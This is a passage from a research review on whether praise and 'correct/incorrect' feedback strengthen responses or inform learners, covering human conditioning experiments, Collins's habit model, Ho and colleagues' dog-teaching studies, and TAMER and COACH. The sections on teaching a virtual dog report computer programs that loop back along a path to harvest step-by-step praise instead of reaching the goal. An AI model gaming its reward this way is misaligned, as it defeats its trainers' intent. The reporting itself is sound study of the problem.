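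In reply to Spielberger and a colleague, DeNike, Greenspoon suggested that one word of the approved kind had become a cue for the next, and that people who described such a sequence were only reporting a pattern already present in their speech. In the Harvard replication, only people whose speech had changed could report what the experimenter was approving. This is consistent with Greenspoon's view that the change came first, but it is equally consistent with people working out the pattern first and changing their speech as a result.

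None of Dulany's subjects mentioned plural nouns, which suggests that his questions had not simply revealed the answer. They might still have thought of the idea about categories only when he asked. An experimenter could ask during the session instead, but asking people halfway through whether they have noticed a pattern is likely to make them look for one.

In 1962 Dulany distinguished three things a person might report: knowing what brought approval, knowing which response the experimenter wanted, and intending to give that response. If people choose their words deliberately, their intentions should predict what they say better than their knowledge does. Performance correlated 0.71 with intention, 0.57 with knowing what the experimenter wanted, and 0.36 with knowing what brought approval. This roughly fits the information account, because a person can know what brings approval and not care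 to get it. But Dulany's subjects reported their intentions afterwards too, and someone who remembers saying "I" repeatedly may conclude that they meant to.

### Keeping people too busy to think

Since interviews can't establish which came first, a better experiment would stop people from working out the pattern and see whether approval still affects them. Dixon and William Oakes tried this in 1965. They ran a standard verbal conditioning task with ten seconds between trials, and gave one group a complicated colour-naming task in the gaps. If people need those seconds to form and test ideas about the approval, the colour-naming group should have changed their responses less.

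Both groups changed by about the same amount. In the group without colour naming, people who could say what brought approval changed more than those who could not. None of Dulany's three measures significantly predicted how much people changed in the colour-naming group.

This is probably the best result for the strengthening account in this dispute, but it is open to two objections. A person may need only a moment to think "she likes that one", and could do so during the trial. Naming colours may also have made people forget their ideas by the time of the interview, which would remove the correlation even if those ideas had guided their answers. The experiment would be much more convincing if Dixon and Oakes had shown separately that colour naming stopped people from spotting patterns.

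Other results suggest that people's interview answers do not always match their behaviour. Moss gave people instructions meant to make them more or less ready to report awareness. Their awareness scores changed but their conditioning did not, which is a reason to distrust the scores, including those of people who seemed unaware. Verplanck reported that he had conditioned people's statements about a card-sorting task separately from the way they sorted the cards, but Dulany later traced the finding to a statistical artefact.

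Kanfer and colleagues varied how easy the pattern was to see. When they approved mildly hostile words paired with neutral ones, some people changed their responses without reporting awareness of the pattern. With intensely hostile words, the effect was larger but appeared only in people who were aware. Approval therefore seemed to work without awareness only when the category was hard to put into words, which is also when an interviewer is most likely to miss a participant's half-formed idea of the pattern.

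### Approval in conversation

Behaviourists also studied approval outside formal experiments. In 1963 Centers had a confederate chat in a waiting room with people who thought they were waiting for an experiment. At first the confederate paid general, noncommittal attention. Later the confederate nodded, agreed or restated what the person had said whenever they gave an opinion, offered information or asked a question. For the last ten minutes the confederate disagreed, disapproved or did not respond. Hineline reports that how often people gave opinions and information systematically followed the approval, but how often they asked questions did not.

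The people in the waiting room did not know that the experiment had begun, so they could hardly have been trying to work out what an experimenter wanted. This answers the objection that people in such studies know they are being tested. But they still had ordinary reasons to respond to approval. Most of us say more about our opinions to someone who seems interested than to someone who keeps disagreeing, and we can tell the two apart without suspecting an experiment. The approval was therefore still informative, even though the purpose of the experiment was hidden.

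People learn something from a casual "good", even when no answer is correct. Ostrom and Goldstein (1970), in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*, had a confederate interview 90 women students about pay television. Some had first seen a questionnaire suggesting that he strongly favoured it, some had seen one suggesting that he strongly opposed it, and some had no information about his view. He read out 12 statements and said "good" either to answers that favoured pay television or to answers that opposed it. Whatever they had read beforehand, the students judged him more favourable to pay television when he had approved favourable answers, so they were treating "good" as evidence of his opinion.

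This makes it hard to tell whether approval works because it is pleasant or because people learn from it what the other person likes. Farley and Hokanson could separate these explanations when the reward was money, because their instructions controlled how much people could learn from a payment. People in the waiting room received no such instructions about nods, so a comparable test is not possible there.

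### Pairings too brief to see

By the early 1970s some psychologists thought the question was settled. In 1972 William Brewer sent his colleagues in the psychology department at the University of Illinois a manuscript that was published in 1974 as the chapter "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". Brewer was rejecting much more than Greenspoon's result, because his claim also covered classical conditioning, in which one stimulus regularly comes before another, as a bell might come before food, whatever the learner does.

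Hineline, a behaviourist, finds it ironic that cognitive psychologists, who had insisted that conditioning required awareness, published many studies in later decades of memories and attitudes that people could not report. He is right that these findings remove any general objection to unconscious influence, but they do not settle whether approval strengthens a response when the person has not noticed that the two are connected.

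The most careful later evidence for unconscious conditioning comes from *Unconscious Conditioning* (Greenwald and De Houwer, 2017). De Houwer had argued in print that human conditioning depends on conscious knowledge, and he agreed to become a co-author only if the effect could be reproduced in his own laboratory in Ghent. A 2013 experiment there with 32 people reproduced it.

In these experiments people pressed one of two keys to classify words as pleasant or unpleasant, or names as male or female. A meaningless string of four consonants, such as DHJF, appeared 75 milliseconds before each word. Patterns of letter fragments hid the string so well that most people could not see it. One string always came before one category and another string before the other. After a few hundred trials the pairing became random. If people had learned the original pairing, they should then have made more mistakes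 when a string came before a word from the other category.

They did so in eight of nine data sets in which the string had lasted at least 58 milliseconds, but not when it was briefer. The effect was small. In the experiment that the Ghent laboratory repeated, accuracy was about 7 per cent greater when string and word matched the earlier pairing. In the largest experiment that also tested people's knowledge of the pairing, no one knew it fully, and their scores were spread evenly around zero.

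Greenwald and De Houwer's study had the same statistical problem as the short interviews. If a test of whether people can see the strings is unreliable, some who saw them will score as though they had not. Greenwald and De Houwer created ten artificial data sets with no unconscious effect, and eight falsely showed one. Correcting for measurement error removed the false effect from all eight. The effect remained significant in the seven real data sets to which they could apply the correction.

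In another experiment, people were shown the strings clearly partway through, and some were taught the reverse of the true pairing. Almost all of them learned it, but this made no difference to the conditioning effect, which suggests that the effect did not depend on what people consciously believed.

The results changed when the interval was 375 milliseconds and everyone could see the strings. Only people who could report the pairing showed conditioning. In the first block of test trials, the data from people unaware of the pairing favoured no conditioning over some conditioning by 21 to 1.

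Greenwald and De Houwer gave feedback on responses but were not testing its effect. During training, the word "ERROR" appeared in red for a fifth of a second after a wrong classification, and an exclamation mark turned red when a person responded within the time allowed. Everyone received this feedback, so there was no comparison group without it. They also could not say whether a string had become linked to a key press, to particular words or to the category of those words. A string and a category could have become linked just by appearing together, as in Estes's theory, although Estes assumed that the person had perceived both.

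The murmured "mmm-hmm" in Greenspoon's procedure is plainly audible and takes longer than 75 milliseconds to say, so the procedure is more like the experiments with visible strings than those with strings people could not see. In the visible-string experiments, people who did not notice the pairing did not learn it.

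## Present-day experiments on "correct" and "incorrect" feedback

The verbal conditioning experiments depended on people not noticing which words earned approval. Most later researchers told people that "correct" and "incorrect" referred to the answer just given, and measured what people learned. These later experiments don't show how unnoticed approval affects people, but they show much more precisely what learners do with feedback they understand.

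### Severe scoring and money

Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, distinguished two functions of feedback. Its inferential function is to tell learners how the task works, and its evaluative function is to tell them how well they are doing. The two are easy to confuse. A student who gets a poor grade for an essay may have written badly or may have a strict teacher, and cannot tell which from the grade alone.

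This distinction does not exactly match the one between strengthening and information, because an evaluation is also information. But the evaluation is the part of feedback that pleases or annoys people, so if satisfaction strengthens responses automatically, scoring the same decisions more harshly or kindly should change what people learn.

In their first experiment, 121 people saw a number on a screen and chose another number between 1 and 1,000. The best choice, *D*, depended almost entirely on the number they had seen, but nobody told them so. After each choice, *Q*, they saw a score, their average score so far and two other numbers that offered limited clues to how the task worked. The formula for the score was

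points = 500 − *a* × (*Q* − *D*)²

The constant *a* sets how heavily the score penalizes errors. Hogarth and colleagues used 0.01 for a lenient version of the task, 0.05 for an intermediate one and 0.50 for a severe one. Participants did not know the formula, under which an error of 50 scored 475 points in the lenient version and −750 in the severe one.

Half of the people could earn up to $5, at one cent for each point their average score was above zero. The others knew their pay did not depend on their score. They lacked an incentive only in the weakest sense, since their task was still to get as many points as possible and they had good reason to repeat a good choice.

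The table shows how accurately people chose over 60 trials. Accuracy is 500 minus the average distance from the best choice, so it does not depend on how severe the scoring was.

| Scoring | Accuracy of people paid by score | Accuracy of people paid regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 359 | 289 |
| Intermediate | 351 | 356 |
| Severe | 301 | 319 |

Money clearly helped only under lenient scoring, and the apparent harm under severe scoring was not statistically reliable. Hogarth and colleagues thought that people keep and refine a strategy after good scores and look for another after bad ones, and that money strengthens both tendencies. People's choices roughly fit this explanation. In the second half of the lenient task, the paid group applied their strategies much more consistently than the unpaid group, but in the severe task they were slightly less consistent.

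A simpler explanation for the severe task is that almost no one could earn the money, since only about one person in twenty averaged more than zero points in the second half.

Staying with what worked and dropping what failed closely resembles the law of effect, but people here were learning a rule that related two numbers. Those who could explain the rule better also chose more accurately, with a correlation of 0.64 in the second half. Understanding the rule may have improved their scores, but good scores may also have helped them work out the rule. In a later experiment, Hogarth and colleagues removed the discouraging effects of severe scoring, and people then did better the more severe it was. The information account can easily explain this, because severe scoring makes small mistakes easier to see.

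*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people. Three of them confirmed earlier findings that people who receive failure feedback tune out and learn less. "Wrong" could therefore teach less than "right" because people take in less information after hearing it, even if neither word strengthens or weakens the response it follows.

One result is harder to explain by the information in the feedback. *Feedback Valence Affects Auditory Perceptual Learning Independently of Feedback Probability* describes training listeners to distinguish sounds of slightly different frequency. One group received positive feedback on 10 per cent of trials, and another received negative feedback on 90 per cent. Both indicated poor performance, but only the group with the rare positive feedback improved significantly. Across all four groups, positive feedback led to more learning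 than negative feedback, though the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). The pleasantness of feedback may therefore contribute to learning beyond the information it provides. However, the training measured improvement in hearing rather than repetition of an answer, and pleasant feedback may simply have kept people trying.

### Telling people what they already know

If "right" strengthens an answer, people who hear it after a correct answer should remember that answer better than people who hear nothing. Pashler and colleagues tested this in 2005. People studied the English translations of words in Luganda, a Ugandan language, and then tried to recall them. After each attempt they received no feedback, learned whether they were correct, or saw the correct translation. They took a second test immediately and a third test a week later.

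The kind of feedback did not affect how people did on the second test if they had already translated the word correctly. After a mistake, only the correct translation helped. Being told they were wrong helped no more than getting no feedback, because it did not supply the missing word.

Thorndike's learners had mostly guessed, so "right" told them something new. Pashler's learners had studied the translations, and people who recall a word often know that it is correct. Later experiments that gave only "right" or "wrong" as feedback fit this difference. The feedback did not generally improve people's memory for their correct answers, either for vocabulary or for facts from a prose passage. But in a further experiment, people remembered a correct answer better after "right" if they had not been confident of it.

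Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *Correcting a Metacognitive Error*, had found a large benefit of this kind. People answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and received feedback on half of the questions. On a final test without answer options, feedback doubled the retention of correct answers first given with low confidence. The feedback included the correct answer, so part of the gain may have come from reading it again.

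*The costs and benefits of providing feedback* (2010) objects that some of those answers were probably guesses, made after ruling out one or two options, so it is no surprise that feedback helped. This matters to the dispute over Thorndike's law because "right" helps mainly when people do not already know that they are right.

Even if "right" strengthens answers, it may have little effect on confident ones, because they are usually strong already. Stephens found such a limit during the debate over Thorndike's results in the 1930s and 1940s. These experiments cannot exclude that explanation, because everyone in them was trying to remember the answers. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to find confident answers that people tend to forget within a week, and show that "right" doesn't make people less likely to forget those either.

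### Two pictures or six

Anne Collins, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies what people learn from "correct" and "incorrect" over many attempts. In her task, a person sees a picture, such as a cat, and presses one of three keys. Each picture always has the same correct key, which the person has to find by trial and error. Every picture comes up at least ten times in a block.

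The important feature is the number of pictures, which varies from two to six. Working memory, which keeps a few things in mind for a short time, can easily handle two. The cat returns within three trials, and the person still remembers which key they pressed and what happened. With six pictures, the cat may not return for eleven trials, and the person has five other pictures to keep track of.

People duly learn two pairs almost at once and six pairs gradually. A process that built up each pair separately, without any limit on how many it could hold, would work equally well for two or six. Collins can therefore use the difference between small and large blocks to estimate how much working memory contributes. In her model, the probability of pressing a key is

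*w* × (probability from working memory) + (1 − *w*) × (probability from the slower process)

and the weight *w* falls once the number of pictures exceeds the person's capacity. For example, someone who can hold three pairs might rely on working memory with a weight of 0.9 for two or three pictures, but only 0.45 for six.

Researchers had usually described the slower process with a rule from reinforcement learning, a family of mathematical models in which rewards gradually change the value of an action. After each press, the value *Q* of pressing that key for that picture changes as follows:

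new *Q* = *Q* + *α* × (*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and *α* sets the step size. "Correct" therefore raises the value of the key and "incorrect" lowers it, much as in Thorndike's original law.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this rule on seven sets of data from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. She had earlier circulated the work under the blunter title *RL or not RL?*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. She concluded that the slower process follows a different rule:

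new *H* = *H* + *α* × (1 − *H*)

Because 1 replaces *r*, the association *H* between the picture and the key grows after both "correct" and "incorrect". The slower process just makes people more likely to repeat what they did before.

### Making the same mistake again

Both rules predict that people will learn to press the correct key, so Collins looked at their mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. The table shows an invented learner who has seen the cat ten times, with all strengths starting at one third and *α* set to 0.1.

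| Key | Presses so far | Feedback | Strength under the reward rule | Strength under Collins's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Correct | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 3 | Incorrect | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| C | 1 | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Key A is strongest under both rules. But if the learner makes another mistake, key C is more likely under the reward rule, having been called "incorrect" only once, and key B is more likely under Collins's rule.

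Across all trials in the six data sets from the standard task, people tended to avoid the mistake they had made more often, so they learned from "incorrect". The tendency was very strong with few pictures and weaker with more. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five data sets that included blocks of that size. In two data sets it reversed late in learning, when people with many pictures to learn mostly repeated their more frequent mistake.

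The reward rule could not reproduce this, even when Collins let "incorrect" have no effect on the slower process. That version resembles Thorndike's revised law, in which "right" strengthens and "wrong" does nothing. It fails because working memory still has some influence with six pictures and steers people away from their mistakes, so something else has to pull them back toward those mistakes. The model fitted best in all six sets when Collins let the slower process treat "incorrect" as another success.

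The same kind of model performed best in a version of the task where feedback was sometimes misleading. The correct key produced positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time, so the 34 participants had to combine the results of several attempts.

By itself, the slower process could never learn the task, because it would strengthen right and wrong presses alike. But working memory makes people press the correct key more often, and the slower process then strengthens the key they press most. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, the resulting habit closely resembled one built by rewards. "Correct" can therefore seem to strengthen a response when people are really remembering what worked, repeating it on purpose and gradually forming a habit. Collins has in effect revived an idea that Thorndike gave up, that repetition alone strengthens a response.

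In one dataset, 30 people tried to gain points in half of the blocks and to avoid losing them in the other half. A zero meant a wrong answer when the alternative was +1 and a right answer when it was −1. People behaved no differently in the two kinds of block, so they evidently responded to what the zero meant in each, as the information account predicts.

Collins describes the slower process as indifferent to outcomes, which is a little too strong. In her best model for the standard task, "correct" and "incorrect" both strengthen a response, but "correct" may strengthen it somewhat more. She also found that a model with three processes (working memory, habit and the reward rule) could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it did not fit better overall. In some earlier experiments, people's choices in a test long after training, when working memory could not help, agreed with standard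 reinforcement learning.

The tendency to repeat old mistakes may not be a habit either, because Buchwald's explanation of why Thorndike's learners repeated so many wrong answers may also apply here. With six pictures to follow, people may well remember that they pressed key B for the cat but forget that it was wrong, and so press it again. In Collins's model, working memory never loses the outcome while keeping the response, so such repetitions must have another cause in that model. Asking people now and then which key they last pressed for a picture, and whether it was correct, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

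### Making a picture into a reward

The word "correct" is familiar and has long had pleasant associations. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, replaced such feedback with abstract images that participants had never seen. Once participants knew which image meant success, they could learn from it, though less well than from points.

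Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, investigated why abstract images work less well than numbers as feedback. People learned which key was correct for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press brought "+1" and an incorrect one "+0". In other blocks, each trial began with two abstract images labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and the feedback was one of those images without its label.

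In the first experiment, 54 people learned better from points than from goal images, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block. Their learning got worse as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four. They also had to press a separate key to collect each success, and they did this equally accurately in all the blocks, so they had not failed to recognise the images.

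Using more images also gave people more chances to confuse them. So in a second experiment, with 51 people, every goal block had eight geometric figures, half of them goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They chose the correct keys more often when one feature was enough. They also recognised the goals better in those blocks, but better recognition did not seem to explain the whole difference in learning.

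Molinaro and Collins think people at first use working memory to keep track of which image means success, which leaves less for learning the keys. With practice, they may reduce the goals to a simple rule and store it in long-term memory. "+1" and a goal image carry the same information about the last press, so the content of the feedback can't explain the difference in learning by itself. The information account also has to include the effort of interpreting the feedback.

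Much of this is consistent with Thorndike's view. An instruction may turn an image into a satisfier, which then strengthens the response automatically. Molinaro and Collins assume that once a person has judged the image a success, it acts as a reward in a learning process of this general kind. Their experiments examine how an outcome becomes a reward, and every learner in them wanted to find the correct keys.

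Animals can also come to value a signal for its own sake. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness, but the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. Similarly, people may like hearing "correct" even when it leads to nothing else. However, the rats pressed the lever because it produced the cue, and Wallach and Henle's subjects had no such reason to repeat a number, however much they liked hearing "right".

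### Reward signals in the brain

McDougle and colleagues also scanned people's brains and found that the new images produced reliable reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in learning from rewards. They also found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and control, may help shape these responses.

The brain seems to treat a meaningless picture as a reward, which is consistent with both accounts because both require the brain to register success. A person who sees the goal image gets what they were aiming for, probably feels some pleasure, and learns a fact worth remembering. The signal could reflect any of these, and none of them shows that the signal automatically strengthened the preceding response.

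In most experiments on choice, the most rewarding option is also the one people are asked to find. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option instead of the best. An option's fit with the current goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did, although the brain also carried separate signals of expected reward. The study tested choice rather than feedback, but its results are a good reason not to treat activity in a "reward" area as a measure of reward.

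Comparing brain activity after paid and unpaid feedback would not settle whether feedback informs or reinforces. A larger signal after paid feedback might reflect more pleasure, but people also attend more closely when money is at stake. A similar signal after both would not show that reward works without motivation, because unpaid people usually have motives of their own. Rigoli points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, win the experimenter's admiration or comply.

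Collins had to reconcile her results with many studies in which brain activity follows the predictions of reinforcement learning. She suggests that the reward circuits may support a more deliberate kind of learning than researchers usually assume, while habits form elsewhere in the brain. Or the circuits may learn the value of each action but have little influence on what people do in tasks like hers. In either case, a scan could show a clear brain response to "correct" even if that response did not automatically make the person repeat the last key press.

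A more informative study would scan people's brains during a task like Wallach and Henle's, in which they want to be right but know that the right answers will change. If "correct" strengthens answers automatically, people should be more likely to repeat an answer later if their brains responded more strongly to "correct", even though they remember that the answer is no longer useful.

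## What people mean by the feedback they give to a learner

The experiments so far studied the person who receives feedback, but the person who gives it also has some idea of how it will work. A dog owner might give a biscuit to make sitting worth repeating, or to let the dog know that sitting was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tried to find out which of these two purposes people have in mind.

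Giving a dog a biscuit for sitting down can serve either to inform the dog or to reinforce the behavior. Ho and colleagues point out that feedback can serve both purposes whenever the learner only has to choose one of several actions, as in most of the experiments on "right" and "wrong". They therefore designed a task with several steps in a row, in which the two kinds of teaching should look different.

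### Walking a dog home

People had to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The correct route went from A through B, C and D to the house.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | House |
| B | Garden | Garden |
| A | Garden | Garden |

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 dogs take a single step. Together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. After each step, people moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between. Ho and colleagues scored the responses from −1 to +1.

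### Why praise for every step can fail

Suppose a teacher gives the dog 1 point for each step along the path towards the house and 2 points for entering the house, which ends the day. The teacher takes away 1 point for each step into or within the garden, and gives 1 point for stepping back out. The dog can take ten steps a day.

Going straight to the house does not earn a dog the most points. The table shows the points that three routes earn from this teacher and from another. This teacher may ignore or punish backward steps on the path. The other gives 2 points for arriving, punishes steps in the garden and ignores everything else.

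| Route | Praise for each step, backward steps ignored | Praise for each step, backward steps cost 1 | Praise only for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the house | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Back and forth between D and C three times, then the house | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Once round through the garden, then the house | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If backward steps are punished, the dog gains nothing by pacing up and down the path, but it can still gain points by walking a longer loop. It earns 3 points from A to D, loses 2 in the garden and earns 1 for leaving it, so it returns to A with a gain of 2 points and can start again. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle.

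Without a daily limit, the dog might never go in. Suppose it values a point one step away at a fraction *γ* of a point now, a point two steps away at *γ*², and so on. If the teacher ignores backward steps, a dog at D can enter the house for 2 points or pace for ever, which is worth

*γ* + *γ*³ + *γ*⁵ + … = *γ* / (1 − *γ*²)

Pacing is worth more than 2 points when *γ* is above about 0.78. Only a fairly short-sighted dog goes home.

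A teacher who thinks of feedback as a reward should avoid such loops, for example by rewarding the learner only for arriving, but a teacher who uses feedback to show which steps are right has no reason to avoid them. In the experiment, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop. To avoid assuming that a treat makes up for a shock, Ho and colleagues based this count on each person's answers about whether a dog would welcome various sequences, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. The long loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points on their scale.

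Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and suggested that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route. That is plausible, but fewer than half of the teachers clearly used feedback to mark each action as right or wrong.

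Loops were about as common in physical feedback as in spoken feedback. Ho and colleagues had 40 people give feedback on a scale of physical outcomes (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 on a scale of spoken ones, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people praise small steps only until the learner has got the idea. They had 41 people teach a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got, and then walked the route perfectly for seven days. Praise for the steps before the house declined but was still roughly 0.4 at the end. By then the long loop earned only 0.19 points on average, which was not reliably more than zero. So people's feedback moved slowly towards a pattern that would suit a dog collecting points.

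### Learners that collect praise and learners that infer a route

In the last experiments, the dog actually learned from the feedback. There were three versions with 180 teachers in each, and every teacher trained one of six computer programs over ten days. The teachers were promised a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone.

Four of the programs added up feedback and chose steps that would earn the most over time. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead with a map of the grid. The remaining two programs used feedback as evidence about the route the teacher had in mind. They considered many possible plans, each of which assigned one step to every tile, and updated the probability of each plan after every piece of feedback *f*:

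P(plan | all feedback) ∝ P(plan) × P(*f*₁ | plan) × P(*f*₂ | plan) × …

In this calculation, the probability of feedback *f* is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^(−2*f*)) if the plan includes the step the dog just took, and to 1 / (1 + e^(2*f*)) if it does not. If the program starts with all 2,592 plans equally likely and the dog gets treats, scored as +1, for going up from A, the probability that up is correct rises from 50 to 88 per cent. More treats for the same step raise that probability further, but the calculation does not reward the program for going back to collect them.

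All six programs learned to stay mostly on the path, but only the two that inferred a route consistently went into the house. The other four exploited the praise for steps along the way by moving in loops. Their teachers did not praise those steps less in response, and in one version they praised them slightly more when the program could plan ahead. Programs that planned were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error because they were better at finding these loops. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

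The task was possible. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who rewarded the dog only for arriving and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards, and this teacher succeeded with all six programs.

Ho and colleagues concluded that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments as communication. Their evidence shows more clearly what people were not doing than that they were communicating. A teacher could use rewards as incentives to lead a dog along a path and fail to foresee that the dog would loop back to collect more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. Some teachers carried on with the same rewards after the dog began to pace, which is stronger evidence, but they saw only the pacing and may not have worked out its cause in ten days.

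The results also do not contradict Thorndike's law of effect. If praise strengthens each step it follows, a dog praised for going up from A and B and right from C and D should learn to take those steps, without planning a detour to earn more praise. Step-by-step praise therefore suits both a learner that follows Thorndike's law and one that understands what the teacher means. The teachers' feedback was badly designed only for a learner that looks ahead and tries to collect as much praise as it can.

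### Three ways for a machine to use praise

Engineers had already run into the looping problem when they tried to let people train robots and game-playing programs by pressing buttons for "good" and "bad". A program needs a definite rule for how to respond to each press.

One option is to treat feedback as reward to accumulate. If the program takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives feedback *f* and arrives in situation *s*′, a standard rule from reinforcement learning is

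new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*f* + *γ* × best *Q* in *s*′ − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

This approach adds expected future reward to the reward rule that Collins tested on people's key presses. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recount in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that engineers had some success using it to control a prosthetic arm and in a program that learned from users of an online chat room. But the chat-room program ran into difficulties as its users gave less feedback over time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone traced the loops to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback, which causes trouble when the program gives future reward nearly full weight.

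Knox and Stone had earlier proposed a different rule, TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Despite its name, TAMER treats feedback as a judgement of the action. Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the program need not look ahead. It just learns to predict the trainer's feedback *h*:

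new *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) = *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*h* − *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*))

and takes the action with the highest prediction. In practice, it adjusts a model that also makes predictions for situations it has not met. On the grid, a TAMER dog at D predicts 2 points for entering the house and none for stepping back, so it enters.

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone tested their program partly on the video game Tetris. They reported that it cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. Human feedback can therefore save a great deal of practice. But the rival programs had no human trainer, so the comparison did not test whether judgements work better than accumulated reward.

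TAMER is based on the assumption that a trainer judges the same action the same way throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the learner improves, so they chose learning methods that could adapt to this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption by telling people that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task. The dog then behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

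MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people compare an action with the learner's present behaviour. They identified feedback with what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner now does

A step worth 6 has an advantage of +4 for a learner whose usual step is worth 2, and −4 for one whose usual step is worth 10. Their program, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses the feedback directly to change its policy *π*, the probabilities with which it chooses actions:

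change in *θ* = *α* × *f* × (gradient of *π*(*s*, *a*)) / *π*(*s*, *a*)

*θ* stands for the settings that determine the policy, and the gradient is the direction in which to change them to make action *a* more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The program takes some actions more often than others, and so gets more feedback on them. Dividing by *π* corrects for this. If trainers report advantages, the rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve.

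The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The "alright" dog was doing what it usually did, so its step had an advantage of zero, but people still punished it. The "good" dog had got worse and should have received the harshest feedback, but its average feedback was slightly milder than the "alright" dog's, and the difference was not reliable. Ho and colleagues' teachers also kept praising a dog that had been perfect for a week, although its correct steps no longer had any advantage. People seem to judge an action partly against the learner's past behaviour and partly against the right answer.

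MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones, not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one case, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for the same thing, the robot moved off.

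Suppose, for example, that the quick rewards had raised TAMER's prediction for staying to 4, and its prediction for moving forward is 2. A single reward of 1 is less than the predicted 4, so with *α* at 0.8 the prediction for staying falls to 1.6, and the robot moves. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison was informal, however, and the trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who used the training strategies that COACH was meant to support.

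Neither program learns from silence. But silence can mean "wrong" when the trainer never scolds, as it can in the word-list experiments, or "right" when the trainer never praises. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) therefore designed programs that treat feedback as distinct signals whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy.

Later researchers added deep neural networks to TAMER and COACH so that the programs could handle complex input. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this for TAMER. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did it for COACH, still treating feedback as an estimate of advantage, and tested the result on raw images from Minecraft. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objected that the test tasks were toy problems. TAMER's separate model of human judgement resembles the reward models that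 developers fit to preference labels when training language models.

### How learners take the message

TAMER stores a prediction of the trainer's judgement and consults it before each choice, much as people do according to the information account. If an engineer programmed it to ignore approval, its behaviour would change at once but its predictions would remain. COACH stores no separate record of the feedback. "Good" makes the preceding action more likely, which is very close to Thorndike's law, although COACH's inventors justified the rule by what trainers mean to convey. A teacher can therefore intend feedback as information even if the learner is built only to be reinforced by it.

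Ho and colleagues' results on teachers cannot show how learners process feedback. They thought it likely that children and dogs can interpret a teacher's feedback as communication, because people easily trained programs that did. But Thorndike's learner could also learn from praise for each correct step, so successful teaching does not show that the learner interprets feedback as communication. Ho and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether human and animal learners do.

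Much of the related evidence also concerns what people expect of a learner. *Punishment*, for example, reports that people expect a punishment to work as well when it only sends a message as when it also imposes a loss on the offender. Some evidence comes from learners themselves. Ho and colleagues describe research by Meyer and others in which praise pleased learners who thought the teacher did not know their ability. Those who thought the teacher did know it took praise badly and criticism well, perhaps because praise for an easy success suggests low expectations. This shows that people interpret praise, but the research measured how learners felt and how able they thought they were, not whether they repeated the praised response.

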